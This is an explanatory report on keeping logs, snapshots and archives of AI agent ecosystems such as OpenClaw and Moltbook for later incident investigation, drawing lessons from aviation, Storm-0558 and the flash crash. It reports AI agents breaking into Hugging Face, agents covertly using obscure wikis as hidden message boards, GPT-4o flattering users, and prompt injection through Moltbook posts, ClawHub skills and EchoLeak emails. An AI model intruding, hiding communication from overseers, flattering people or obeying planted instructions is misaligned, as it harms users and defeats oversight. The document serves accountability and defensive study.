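# Preserving the records of early AI agent ecosystems for later investigation

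## What is an agent ecosystem, and why keep its records?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. During 2026, agents began to work in very large numbers on shared websites and shared software, where the output of one agent can become the input of another. Some failed in ways their makers had not intended. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From May to July, other agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, used little-visited public wikis as message boards. Anyone investigating how such an episode began has to work from the records that still exist. Preservation here means keeping those records long enough, and in good enough order, for a later investigator to use them.

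### What one run leaves behind

A chatbot takes a message and returns a reply, whereas an agent works in a loop, which Cohney (2026) describes in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*. The model writes a command, the computer runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model treats that result as if the user had typed it. It then writes the next command, and the loop continues until the model writes a closing message for the user.

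Every turn of the loop produces text, and all of this text in order makes up the transcript of the run. The transcript includes the prompt, which contains the instructions and material the model starts from. It often includes a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. It also includes tool calls, which are requests to outside software, and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents by the company that makes the Claude models, defines the transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results.

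Complete transcripts are a laboratory standard, and outside the laboratory different people often hold different parts of the record. The people who discovered the wiki messages could read what the agents had posted, but the chain of thought behind the posts stayed inside OpenAI. Even a full transcript covers only the agent's side of events. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript ends with the statement that the flight is booked. The airline's database shows whether the reservation exists, and Anthropic calls that final state of the world the outcome. An investigator needs both the transcript and the outcome, because the interesting failures include those where the two disagree.

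Many agents also keep memory files, which carry information from one run into the next.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is an agent framework, the software that runs a model in a loop, passes its commands to the computer and stores the results. Peter Steinberger wrote it as a weekend project in Austria. People download it, run it on their own machines and message it for help with things like email and calendars. It was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*), so anyone searching old records has to try all three names.

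The agent's memory consists of ordinary text files. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists five default files. SOUL.md sets out how the agent should behave, and IDENTITY.md describes the agent itself. Facts about its owner go in USER.md and a list of its tools in TOOLS.md, while HEARTBEAT.md covers when it should contact other applications and how. Both the user and the agent can edit these files, so an agent's character may change between March and June because one of them rewrote a line.

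Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026. A US non-profit foundation with its own full-time staff now looks after OpenClaw, though Steinberger still makes the technical decisions and OpenAI is one of the main donors, according to the foundation's announcement on the project's site. The project is growing by 4.5 million new agents a week, according to the same announcement. The foundation maintains the code, but most of the agents' transcripts and memory files are on their users' own disks.

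Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for such agents, which Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Only agents are meant to post, comment and vote, while people watch. Once its owner gives it access, an OpenClaw agent runs one command to read the site and another to post. A person can type the same commands, so any given post may not have been written by an agent. Within a week the site had more than a million registered agents, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026).

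On 10 March, 41 days after the launch, Meta announced that it had agreed to buy Moltbook and would bring its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that the parties did not disclose the price and expected to close the deal in the middle of the month. Curry (2026), in *Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands*, thought it unclear whether Meta would leave the site open or take it offline for its own research. Meta kept it running, and it was still active in December 2026. But for some days in March, whether the largest record of agents talking to one another would stay public depended on a business decision in which researchers had no part.

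### How separate agents come to form an ecosystem

An agent ecosystem is a collection of many agents that can affect one another, together with the models, software, platforms and people they depend on. The agents can affect one another without exchanging messages.

When *Agents Unleashed* described OpenClaw, its default models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, though others were available. Thousands of owners who didn't know each other were therefore running the same few models, and a weakness in one model affected every agent that used it. The shared framework creates a similar risk, because a faulty update reaches everyone who installs it.

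Add-on registries are another link. OpenClaw users share "skills" (instructions and code for particular jobs) through a public site called ClawHub. Nolan (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that within days of the first wave of interest, someone had uploaded 14 skills that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected the computers of people who installed them. One of the skills reached ClawHub's front page.

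Platforms connect agents directly. An agent that reads Moltbook takes in text from strangers, and it cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a post, which security researchers call prompt injection. People are also part of the ecosystem. Nolan reports that the security firm Wiz traced 1.5 million Moltbook agents to about 17,000 human owners, so a count of agents can greatly overstate the number of independent parties.

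Suppose a Moltbook post contains a hidden instruction. An agent on somebody's laptop reads it, installs a skill from ClawHub as the post directs, and repeats the instruction in its own post. Meta has the posts, ClawHub has at least the latest version of the skill, and the laptop has the transcript. The company that served the model may or may not have kept the requests. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a survey of how companies and regulators handle AI failures, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. They are writing about detecting incidents, but the point applies at least as much to reconstructing them. If any one of the four holders has deleted its records, the other three cannot fill the gap.

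### Logs, snapshots and archives

People use these three words loosely, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to know what happened in the past.

A log is a time-ordered record that a system makes automatically as it runs. A transcript is one kind of log. *Session state on disk*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes two kinds of record that the software stores for each agent. The transcript events are append-only, which means the software adds new entries (messages, tool calls, summaries of earlier conversation) after the old ones. The session data, which includes the current session's identifier, the time of last activity and various settings, is not a log because the software overwrites these values as they change. An investigator can use the transcript events to work out an order of events, but the session data alone shows only how things stood at the last update.

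A snapshot solves part of that problem. It is a copy, made at one moment, of something that changes, such as a database, a website, a memory file or a whole machine. Investigators need snapshots of SOUL.md because the version on disk today may not contain the rules that applied on the day of a failure. They also need snapshots of non-technical documents, such as terms of service. Days after the sale to Meta, Moltbook rewrote its terms and added language on users' responsibility for their agents, according to AiNews. An investigator would need a copy from February to know which rules an agent's owner had accepted that month.

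An archive is a collection of records deliberately kept separate from the system that produced them and organised for later use. Gautam and colleagues built one for Moltbook. Their program checked the site for new posts every two minutes, recorded site-wide totals every hour, and filed the results by date for anyone to download. Keeping records separate protects them from the original owner's decisions, but does not make them a complete history. When the program collects the same post twice, its export keeps only the newer version, so an earlier version of an edited post can be lost.

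### The argument for keeping records

Failures begin before anyone recognises them. In the wiki incident, the earliest attempted edit that Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors found dates from 11 May 2026. They published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* 116 days later, on 4 September. Five days after that, Fortune (2026) reported findings that pointed to even earlier activity. A server that erased its logs after 90 days would have lost the 11 May entries by 9 August. Some of the delay was due to OpenAI's silence. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. The gap is therefore shorter for insiders, but an outside investigator still faces all 116 days.

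Better testing and monitoring would narrow the gap, though probably not close it. Tests before release cover the failures that testers have thought of, and Sidhu and colleagues argue that real use produces others. Automatic monitors also miss failures. The same survey cites an analysis of commercial generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure is only a rough guide to agents, but agents that try to hide their behaviour, as some on the wiki did, are probably harder to catch than a service that has stopped working.

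The important records are also hard to identify in advance. The wiki at the centre of the incident had received 20 edits in the previous ten years, and the agents' first successful contributions to it were lists of links. Nobody choosing sites to save in the spring of 2026 would have picked it, or seen much in those edits when skimming them. Records inside companies can be just as hard to judge. Besides the technical context of a failure, Sidhu and colleagues want investigators to have its organisational context, including changes in design or permissions, registers of assumed risks, and who approved what. These records look routine, but investigators may need them to find out why an agent had access to the open internet.

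People are poor at guessing which records will matter, so a rule that deletes whatever looks dull will delete some of the evidence. This is a reason to keep some records that look dull, but it doesn't oblige everyone to keep everything.

A holder who keeps a record can still delete it later, but a deleted record may be impossible to recover. Running the agent again may not reproduce a lost transcript because, according to Anthropic's guide, agents behave differently from one run to the next, even on the same task. Rare behaviour is especially hard to reproduce. If something happens once in a thousand independent runs, there is about a 37% chance that a thousand reruns will never show it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). That calculation assumes that the investigator still has the same model, tools and surroundings. In an ecosystem, the surroundings include other agents, whose messages at the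 time were part of the input.

### The case against

An archive of agent activity is mainly uninteresting spam, but spam can be evidence. On Moltbook, 14.3% of the posts that Gautam and colleagues collected were exact repeats by title and author, and a keyword search marked 64.1% as related to cryptocurrency. Only 0.35% matched their patterns for prompt injection. These labels are rough, but the proportions are believable. Repetition may be the first sign that many accounts share one operator, and the 0.35% comes to more than 9,000 posts, which nobody could have found without collecting the others too.

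Public text is cheap to store. For example, 78 days of Moltbook fitted into 1.45 GiB of compressed files, roughly 400 bytes for each post or comment. Records of the agent runs that produced the posts can take much more space, because a transcript can include every page the agent read and every result it received. A snapshot of a whole machine is larger still. The cost of archiving posts is therefore a poor guide to the cost of keeping full records of what agents did.

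Reading the records takes more work than storing them. Sidhu and colleagues describe monitoring systems that raise so many alerts that sorting the real ones from the false becomes a burden. This is a stronger objection to live monitoring than to preservation, since stored records can stay unread until something goes wrong, and an investigator can then start from a date or an account name. But the records must be labeled with dates and account names for this to work, and someone has to pay for that labeling when the records are stored, before any incident justifies the expense.

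The most serious objection is that stored records leak. In Moltbook's first week, Wiz found that a single key, visible in the website's code, let anyone read and change almost everything in the main database. According to Nolan's report on the site, this exposed the credentials of about 1.5 million agents, tens of thousands of email addresses, and private messages. An intruder could also have rewritten posts, leaving a database that looked intact but was unreliable as evidence. Transcripts from a personal assistant are more sensitive than forum posts because they may contain copies of the owner's mail and files, including messages from people who never agreed to have them stored.

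Leaking a transcript is as irreversible as deleting one, so the case for keeping records is strongest where exposure would do little harm, as with public posts, old terms of service and published skills. It is weakest for the private transcripts on users' disks, although in the Moltbook example above those are the records that would show why the agent acted as it did.

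## How do accident investigators reconstruct the start of a failure?

Air accident investigators have followed an agreed international procedure since 1951, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, adopted Annex 13 to its founding convention. The current text, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), sets out who investigates, what evidence they may take and how they may use it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates air accidents.

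On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of the left side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), almost eighteen months later. The investigators had very good records of some things and none of others, and the mistake they were looking for had happened in a factory more than three months before the flight.

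### Securing the evidence and listing the sources

Under Annex 13, the country where an accident happens must protect the evidence, which includes photographing anything that might be "removed, effaced, lost or destroyed". The investigator in charge gets unhampered access to, and unrestricted control over, the wreckage, the flight recorders and the air traffic records. If a court wants the same evidence, ICAO suggests that a court official personally carry the recordings to the laboratory, so that the court keeps custody while the investigators read them.

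The NTSB sends a "Go Team" of specialists to the scene of a major accident as quickly as it can, while the people who read the recorders meet at its headquarters. After flight 1282, searchers found the plug on the ground along the flight path, but nobody found the four bolts that should have stopped it from sliding upwards.

Investigators then list every record that might bear on the question, including those that turn out to be empty. The list for flight 1282 looked roughly like this.

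| Record | How far back it went | What it gave the investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | About 68 hours | Data for the whole accident flight |
| Quick access recorder (a second data recorder for the airline's own use) | About 32 hours, nine flights | Accelerations and cabin pressure |
| Cockpit voice recorder | 18:31 on the day of the accident | Nothing from the flight |
| Boeing's work-tracking entries | September 2023 | Requests to open the plug and reach some rivets |
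| Badge logs | September 2023 | Who had signed in at the fuselage |
| Text messages with a photograph | 19 September 2023 | The plug shut, with bolts missing |
| Factory security video | 30 days | Nothing |
| Removal record for the plug | Nobody created one | Nothing |

The accident came 108 days after the photograph. Boeing kept video for only 30 days, so the footage had been gone for more than two months. Boeing had no reason at the time to make an exception, and it hadn't hidden the video or destroyed it in bad faith.

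### Aligning the clocks and building one timeline

Each recorder has its own clock, and the clocks rarely agree exactly. Investigators correct for this by finding an event that several records captured. They often use the moment a pilot presses the radio button, because the data recorder logs the press, the voice recorder picks up the words, and air traffic control records the same words. The difference between the recorded times is the correction. Investigators can then put events from every record on one timeline, such as the collapse of cabin pressure on flight 1282 at 17:12:33.

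The factory had no shared clock of this kind, so the September timeline is coarser and consists of periods, with evidence for each. The plug was open by 10:53 on 18 September and still open at 17:09 the next day. The photograph, which Boeing staff exchanged at about 18:39, shows it shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions. The NTSB's investigators did not guess when it was closed, and their chart lists its position from 17:10 to 18:38 as "undetermined".

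The investigators also had to deal with an incorrect record. On 6 September a contract mechanic for Spirit AeroSystems, Boeing's fuselage supplier, recorded that he had replaced five damaged rivets beside the plug. On the same day Boeing's inspectors recorded that somebody had "just painted over" the rivets. According to Spirit, the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another he was working on. An investigator who had only the mechanic's entry would have believed the repair was complete and would have had no reason to ask why anybody opened the plug twelve days later.

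### Testing rival causes

A timeline shows the order of events. To identify a cause, the investigators also had to rule out other explanations, and most of that work was physical.

If the bolts had broken in flight, they should have damaged the holes they passed through. The laboratory found those holes largely free of such damage, and scrape marks on the fittings showed that the plug had moved up and then out. Boeing's engineers calculated that a single lower bolt would have held the plug, as would the two upper bolts without the lower pair, so one or two missing bolts would not explain the failure.

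The investigators then had to explain how a plug with no bolts had stayed on for about 150 flights. They removed the bolts from the matching plug on the right side and pulled it upwards. It did not move at 120 pounds of force, the limit of their gauge, and moved only when two people pulled harder. Boeing's specialists then searched 106,008 acceleration values from the quick access recorder for moments when the aircraft's motion reduced the plug's effective weight. The lowest effective weight was about 25 pounds, compared with its actual weight of 63. The NTSB concluded that the plug had moved upwards by fractions of an inch over many flights until it cleared its stops. The pressurisation system was also a possible cause, because pilots had seen its warning lights on earlier flights, but both of its controllers passed their tests.

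The investigators found the cause without the voice recording or the factory video, though these might have answered other questions. They could do so because they had the plug, a matching undamaged one to experiment on, and the laws of mechanics. Software investigators usually have much less to work with when a record is missing.

### Keeping causes apart from blame

Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Any proceedings about fault must run separately. One reason is that people may stop giving investigators information if what they say appears in other proceedings, as ICAO warns.

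The American system still relies on companies that have a lot to lose. Manufacturers, airlines and unions join an investigation as "parties" and lend it their experts. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that they check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis, and that they may not send lawyers. They can submit their own view of the cause, which goes into the public file. The NTSB alone then decides the probable cause, and its finding cannot be used as evidence in court (NTSB, 2024).

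In June 2024 a Boeing senior vice president told journalists that the company knew which crew had closed the door plug, the crew that prepares aircraft to leave the factory. The NTSB had not authorised the briefing, and it cut off Boeing's access to the information the inquiry was still producing. At a hearing in August the same executive agreed that the interviews had not established who closed the plug, and no one has established it since. Even with the promise of a blame-free inquiry, no one on the door team said they knew who had opened it.

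The inquiry did not need a name to determine the probable cause, which was Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers well enough that they would document removed parts and put them back. It also found that weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, was a contributing factor.

Separation has a limit. When an event turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. This matters for computer break-ins, because an intrusion by AI agents could easily raise the question of crime on its first day.

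### What the recorders hold, and who may listen

A flight data recorder stores measurements from the aircraft's instruments and systems, such as altitude, airspeed, heading and acceleration. Regulations list what it must record, so an investigator knows which measurements to expect before opening it.

A cockpit voice recorder picks up the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and the noises around them. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that investigators can work out engine speed from the engine's pitch, and that clicks and warning tones help establish when something happened. The conversation shows what the crew had noticed and what they intended, which no instrument measures.

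The cockpit voice recorder also records people at work, who cannot switch it off for a private conversation, so the law restricts how the recordings are used. Annex 13 forbids states from releasing voice recordings or transcripts for purposes other than investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future inquiries. The final report may include only the parts relevant to the analysis, and the public should never hear the audio. US law also bars the NTSB from releasing the audio, though the agency can publish relevant parts of a transcript. The FAA may not use a recording to fine pilots or take away their licences.

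Pilots don't regard the existing protections for cockpit recordings as enough. When the FAA proposed longer recordings, 37 of the 114 submissions raised privacy. Some commenters feared leaks, or discipline over earlier flights unrelated to the accident. Others thought that crews would start to censor themselves, which could itself be dangerous. The FAA answered that its protections apply to a recording of any length and that the safety benefit outweighed the concern. But it conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with a recorder once it gets the device back. The FAA's restrictions bind the FAA, but not an employer that holds the same audio. Anyone who proposes to keep agents' private transcripts under similar restrictions would have to deal with that gap, because the company holding the transcripts may also have an interest in using them.

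### From two hours to twenty-five

A cockpit voice recorder starts when the aircraft has power and, once its memory is full, records over the oldest sound. It stops when the power fails after a crash, but after a safe landing it keeps recording until somebody shuts down the aircraft or pulls a circuit breaker.

After Flight 1282 landed safely, the crew did not pull the cockpit voice recorder's circuit breaker, although Alaska's manual told crews to do so as soon as possible after an accident. By the time maintenance staff reached the aircraft, the recorder's two-hour loop had overwritten the audio of the accident. The surviving audio begins at 18:31:29, about an hour and twenty minutes after the plug blew out, so the NTSB could not determine why the captain and a flight attendant had failed to reach each other over the interphone. The cause might have been the equipment, the procedures or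 the training, and each would need a different remedy. Alaska has since made its dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers responsible for saving the recording as well, which seems wise, since pilots who have just landed a damaged aircraft have other things to attend to.

Investigators knew before Alaska Airlines flight 1282 that cockpit audio could be overwritten before anyone saved it. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco instead of the runway and descended to about 100 feet as it flew over aircraft waiting there. By the time the airline understood how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten the audio. The NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders in October 2018. Its report on flight 1282 lists 22 investigations since then that lost useful audio in the same way.

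ICAO had already adopted a 25-hour recorder standard in 2016 for commercial aircraft above 27,000 kilograms made after 1 January 2021. The European Union has a similar rule, so a European airline taking delivery of the same model in the same year would have needed the longer recorder. In the United States, a requirement for 25-hour recorders became law on 16 May 2024, and the FAA issued its final rule on 2 February 2026, more than seven years after the recommendation.

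The rule applies to aircraft that must carry a voice recorder, and its dates depend on the type:

- Airliners, and other large transport aircraft with 30 or more seats, need a 25-hour recorder if their makers built them on or after 16 May 2025.
- For aircraft of 59,525 pounds (27,000 kilograms) or more with fewer than 30 seats, the FAA sets the date of manufacture at 2 February 2027 or later.
- For lighter aircraft the date is 2 February 2029.

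A later FAA notice, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production; Correction Amendment* (2026), took effect on 8 May and fixed typographical, grammatical and formatting errors. For existing airliners, the 2024 law applies instead and gives operators until 16 May 2030 to fit new recorders.

Cost explains some of the delay over older aircraft. On a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one. The FAA estimated that replacing the recorders in the 23,273 existing aircraft that carry them would cost about $582 million for the equipment alone, compared with $151 million for all the new aircraft of the next twenty years. (The NTSB and the recorder maker L3Harris thought the FAA had overcounted the existing fleet.) Installing logs early probably saves money in software too, because adding a log to a system already in use can mean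 changing everything that depends on it.

A 25-hour loop is still short, but it is enough if someone realises within a day that something has gone wrong. In three of the 22 cases the NTSB heard about the event late, and a longer loop helps in such cases only if the NTSB is told before the aircraft has flown for another day.

### Storm-0558: a theft without a record

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Such a key makes the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, so whoever holds it can forge them. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open government and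 business accounts too.

The official account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US officials and private experts. Its form is close to that of an air accident report, but it assigns blame much more freely.

The State Department was able to discover the intrusion because it paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to a mailbox, and its security staff had written their own alarm based on that log. Tests by the US cybersecurity agency CISA later indicated that the intruders could not have avoided leaving traces in the log. Most victims had no such log. Microsoft switched it on for them after the discovery, but could not provide earlier entries because it had never collected them for customers without the licence. The Commerce Department was first given 21 June as the date the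 intruders reached its data, but audit logs that Microsoft supplied later moved that date back to 6 June.

Some of the best evidence came from a server that the intruders had rented from an American hosting firm, which was not itself a target. The government used a legal order to get a copy of the server's disk within a week of the discovery.

Because of the missing logs, Microsoft still did not know how or when the key was stolen nine months after the discovery. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses about how the thieves obtained it, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption, and given each to a team. Nor could anyone establish whether the thieves had taken other keys. Microsoft dated the start of the email intrusion to 15 May using logs that it normally kept for 30 days, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier.

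In September 2023 Microsoft nevertheless wrote that the intruders had most probably found the key in a file recording a computer crash in April 2021. Soon afterwards it realised that it had found no such file containing the key. It corrected the post in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board, and for those six months its customers took the theory for a finding. The NTSB could rule out bad theories about the door plug by pulling on a similar one, but Microsoft had no record against which to test its plausible theory.

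Longer retention alone would not have solved the case. The theft could have happened at any point in several years, and some of the relevant access may never have been logged. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to signing keys and keep those logs for as long as the key is in use, plus at least two years. For the stolen key, which dated from 2016 and still worked in June 2023, that would have meant about nine years of records. For ordinary customer data, the Board asked for six months of retention at no extra charge.

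In July 2023, Microsoft announced wider logging for its standard customers and an increase in their default log retention from 90 days to 180, which began to reach them in October 2023. Premium customers kept a default of one year, with an option of ten. CISA announced that the expanded logs were available from February 2024 to all US federal agencies that used Microsoft's audit service, whatever their licence. Two kinds of entry that show what an intruder searched for remained off by default, and Microsoft strongly recommended that customers turn them on. A 180-day period would cover the 116 days between the first known edit in the wiki incident and the incident's publication, provided that the relevant activity was being logged.

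### The flash crash: many owners, many clocks

A stock market is more like an agent ecosystem than an aircraft is, because it consists of thousands of programs with different owners that react to one another within fractions of a second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier.

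The two responsible regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, took almost five months to reconstruct an event that lasted about half an hour. Their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, was published on 30 September. Its account begins with one large automated order to sell stock index futures regardless of price. The inquiry was slow partly because each exchange had its own records in its own format, and no single record followed an order from the customer through the broker to the exchanges. The account was also incomplete. In 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors needed the order records to charge Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London. They accused him of placing large orders that he meant to cancel, on that day among others. He pleaded guilty the next year, though economists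 still dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

The SEC responded to the 2010 flash crash with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and share options. It required the database in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016, but brokers did not begin reporting until 2020. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, so investigators have less work to do afterwards to align the records. However, the database leaves out futures, the market where the regulators' own account of the crash begins.

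The SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail has been expensive and unpopular. Running costs passed $200 million a year, and the industry fought over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's arrangement for dividing the bill between exchanges and brokers. Critics objected just as strongly to a government-ordered database that tied trades to named people. The SEC dropped social security numbers from the plan in 2020, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring brokers to report customers' names, addresses and years of birth. The disputes have left the record of orders in place but removed much of the personal information, and the funding is still unsettled. Losing the personal information may be a reasonable compromise, because most of a reconstruction depends on knowing that two orders came from the same customer, and a code can show that without a name.

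### Where the comparison with software agents fails

Before today's AI agents existed, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and other autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and internal state. This suits robots quite well because a robot has one body, a known set of sensors and usually one operator.

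Aviation regulators could decide years ahead that altitude and airspeed would matter. It is harder to decide in advance what to record for an agent that works through language, because it writes open-ended text and the important line may be a link in a wiki edit or an instruction in someone else's post. Without a fixed list of parameters, record keepers must either keep most of the text or guess which parts will matter. The next section covers the kinds of record involved and how fast each disappears.

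The larger difference is who owns the records. An airline has both of an aircraft's recorders, and Annex 13 gives one investigator control over them. Several parties hold an agent's records, as in the Moltbook example, each with its own clock and retention period, and nobody has an investigator's authority over all of them. Storm-0558 and the flash crash are therefore better guides here than flight 1282, though less encouraging. Regulators investigating the flash crash could at least compel exchanges and brokers to hand over their records.

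Investigators of agents have one advantage: they can rerun the same model as often as they like if someone has kept the model weights, the tools and the exact inputs. This resembles the experiment with the second door plug, but it doesn't require a spare aircraft. The reruns show a range of things the model might have done, but they don't prove what it did.

Aviation investigations are beginning to cover evidence held in several places. The 2024 edition of Annex 13 applies to certain remotely piloted aircraft from 26 November 2026, and for these it extends the investigator's rights to the pilot's station, the data link and any associated recordings. But ICAO limits this to aircraft with a certified design or an authorised operator, so the investigator starts out knowing what the parts are and whom to ask for them.

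## Which records would investigators of AI agents need, and which vanish first?

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) comes closest to a standard list of the records that investigators of AI agents would need. It adapts methods for analysing human error in aviation and other risky industries. The paper starts from the possible causes of a failure, then identifies the records that would confirm or rule out each one.

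### Three kinds of cause

System factors are the features of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to each use. They are the task, the tools available and the information the agent came across, such as instructions planted in a web page. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the situation. It may have missed or misunderstood something in its input, chosen a bad course of action, or made mistakes in carrying out a sensible one. Ezell and colleagues use the term only for flaws visible in an agent's output, and do not assume that the agent thinks as people do.

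A single failure often has causes of all three kinds, as with EchoLeak, a since-fixed flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot, which had access to the inbox, leak confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public accounts that the scaffolding had let the instructions in and the data out. They couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised that it came from someone else and obeyed anyway, and these two errors would need different repairs.

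To tell such causes apart, they want developers and deployers to keep three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs** contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with the model's reasoning, timestamps and identifiers.
- **System documentation and access** covers how the developer trained the model, what changed between versions, and, in serious cases, access to the same version for a rerun.
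- **Information about tools** includes each tool's version, permissions, errors and state before and after use, for example what was in a shopping cart.

User prompts and web pages help investigators identify only contextual causes, and scaffolding logs only system causes. The model's reasoning and actions help identify all three types of cause, so the transcript is the most useful single record. However, a written chain of thought does not always reflect what led to the model's answer.

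Some causes of a model's behavior don't appear in transcripts. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined badly. An investigator would need the change log to trace that cause, because the conversations would show only the flattery.

### Logs without the text

A company can log every step its agents take and still keep almost none of what they read or wrote. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software makes as it runs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend those formats to agents. A span is one timed step, such as a call to a model. Each span names the operation and the provider and, where available, identifies the agent, its version and the conversation. The agent's instructions and the messages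 it received are "opt-in", so they are recorded only if somebody switches them on. The conventions were still officially in development in November 2026, according to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a paper on tracking what agents cost to run.

There are good privacy reasons for that default, but Zhu and Pu (2026) found in *TelemetrySuffBench* that it makes an investigator's job much harder. They generated 312 logs of simple office tasks, 216 of them with a planted fault. In a faulty run, one component selects a reference to the wrong record. The reference is valid, so nothing looks wrong until a later step updates that record and a final check catches the mismatch. Zhu and Pu then asked five AI models to find the step where the fault began.

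With complete logs, the two best models found the exact step where a failure began 97.2% of the time, and the weakest did so 33.8% of the time. Zhu and Pu then cut the logs down to fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's general format. All five models still detected nearly every failure, but none found the origin more than 0.5% of the time, and almost every answer named the visible symptom instead. Removing only the content of the decisions reduced the score to zero. A human could only have guessed, because the faults came in pairs with different origins, and the two logs in each pair were identical without the decisions.

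These faults are artificial, and an operator who opts in to recording message content would keep more than the cut-down logs contained. Real failures are also harder to trace. On 218 public logs of agents that had failed on their own, the models found the decisive step between 9.6% and 24.3% of the time with the full text, and never without it.

When Zhu and Pu gave the models detailed logs that fitted two origins equally well, two of the five also named a single origin every time. An AI model given an investigation is therefore likely to be somewhat overconfident, as Microsoft was about its crash file.

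### The order of volatility

Forensic investigators collect the shortest-lived evidence first, and call this sequence the order of volatility. On an ordinary computer it runs from the processor and memory to disks and archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a version for AI systems, which runs from the most fleeting evidence to the most stable:

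1. Accelerator memory holds the model's intermediate calculations on the specialised chips that run it. New work can overwrite them within a single request.
2. The assembled context window is everything the model had in front of it for one request, including instructions, conversation and retrieved documents. It usually disappears with the request unless somebody logs it.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit survive only if a capture was running at the time.
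4. The host computer's working memory contains the current state of the agent framework.
5. Request and response logs exist if somebody turned logging on.
6. The retrieval store is the collection of documents that the system searches, and it changes as people add and remove them.
7. Agent traces and agent memory are the saved records of what an agent did and what it carried forward.
8. Model weights and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) are fairly stable.
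9. Training data, with the records of how the developer used it, is the most stable of all.

An investigator who arrives a month later will have accelerator memory and network traffic only if someone set up recording beforehand. Among such records, losing the context window would be most serious, because it would show exactly what the model was responding to when it acted.

Agent memory probably belongs higher on the list of records that vanish first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put it near the stable end, and it is stored on disk, but an agent can rewrite its memory file within minutes and leave no copy of the old one.

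### What OpenClaw leaves on a disk

The order of volatility is a proposal about AI systems in general. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) took measurements on OpenClaw in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. They installed the software on a virtual machine, copied the disk before and after each action, and compared the copies to see what each action had changed.

Transcripts turned out to be the richest source and are fairly hard to lose by accident. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but leaves the file on disk, adding ".deleted" and the time to its name.

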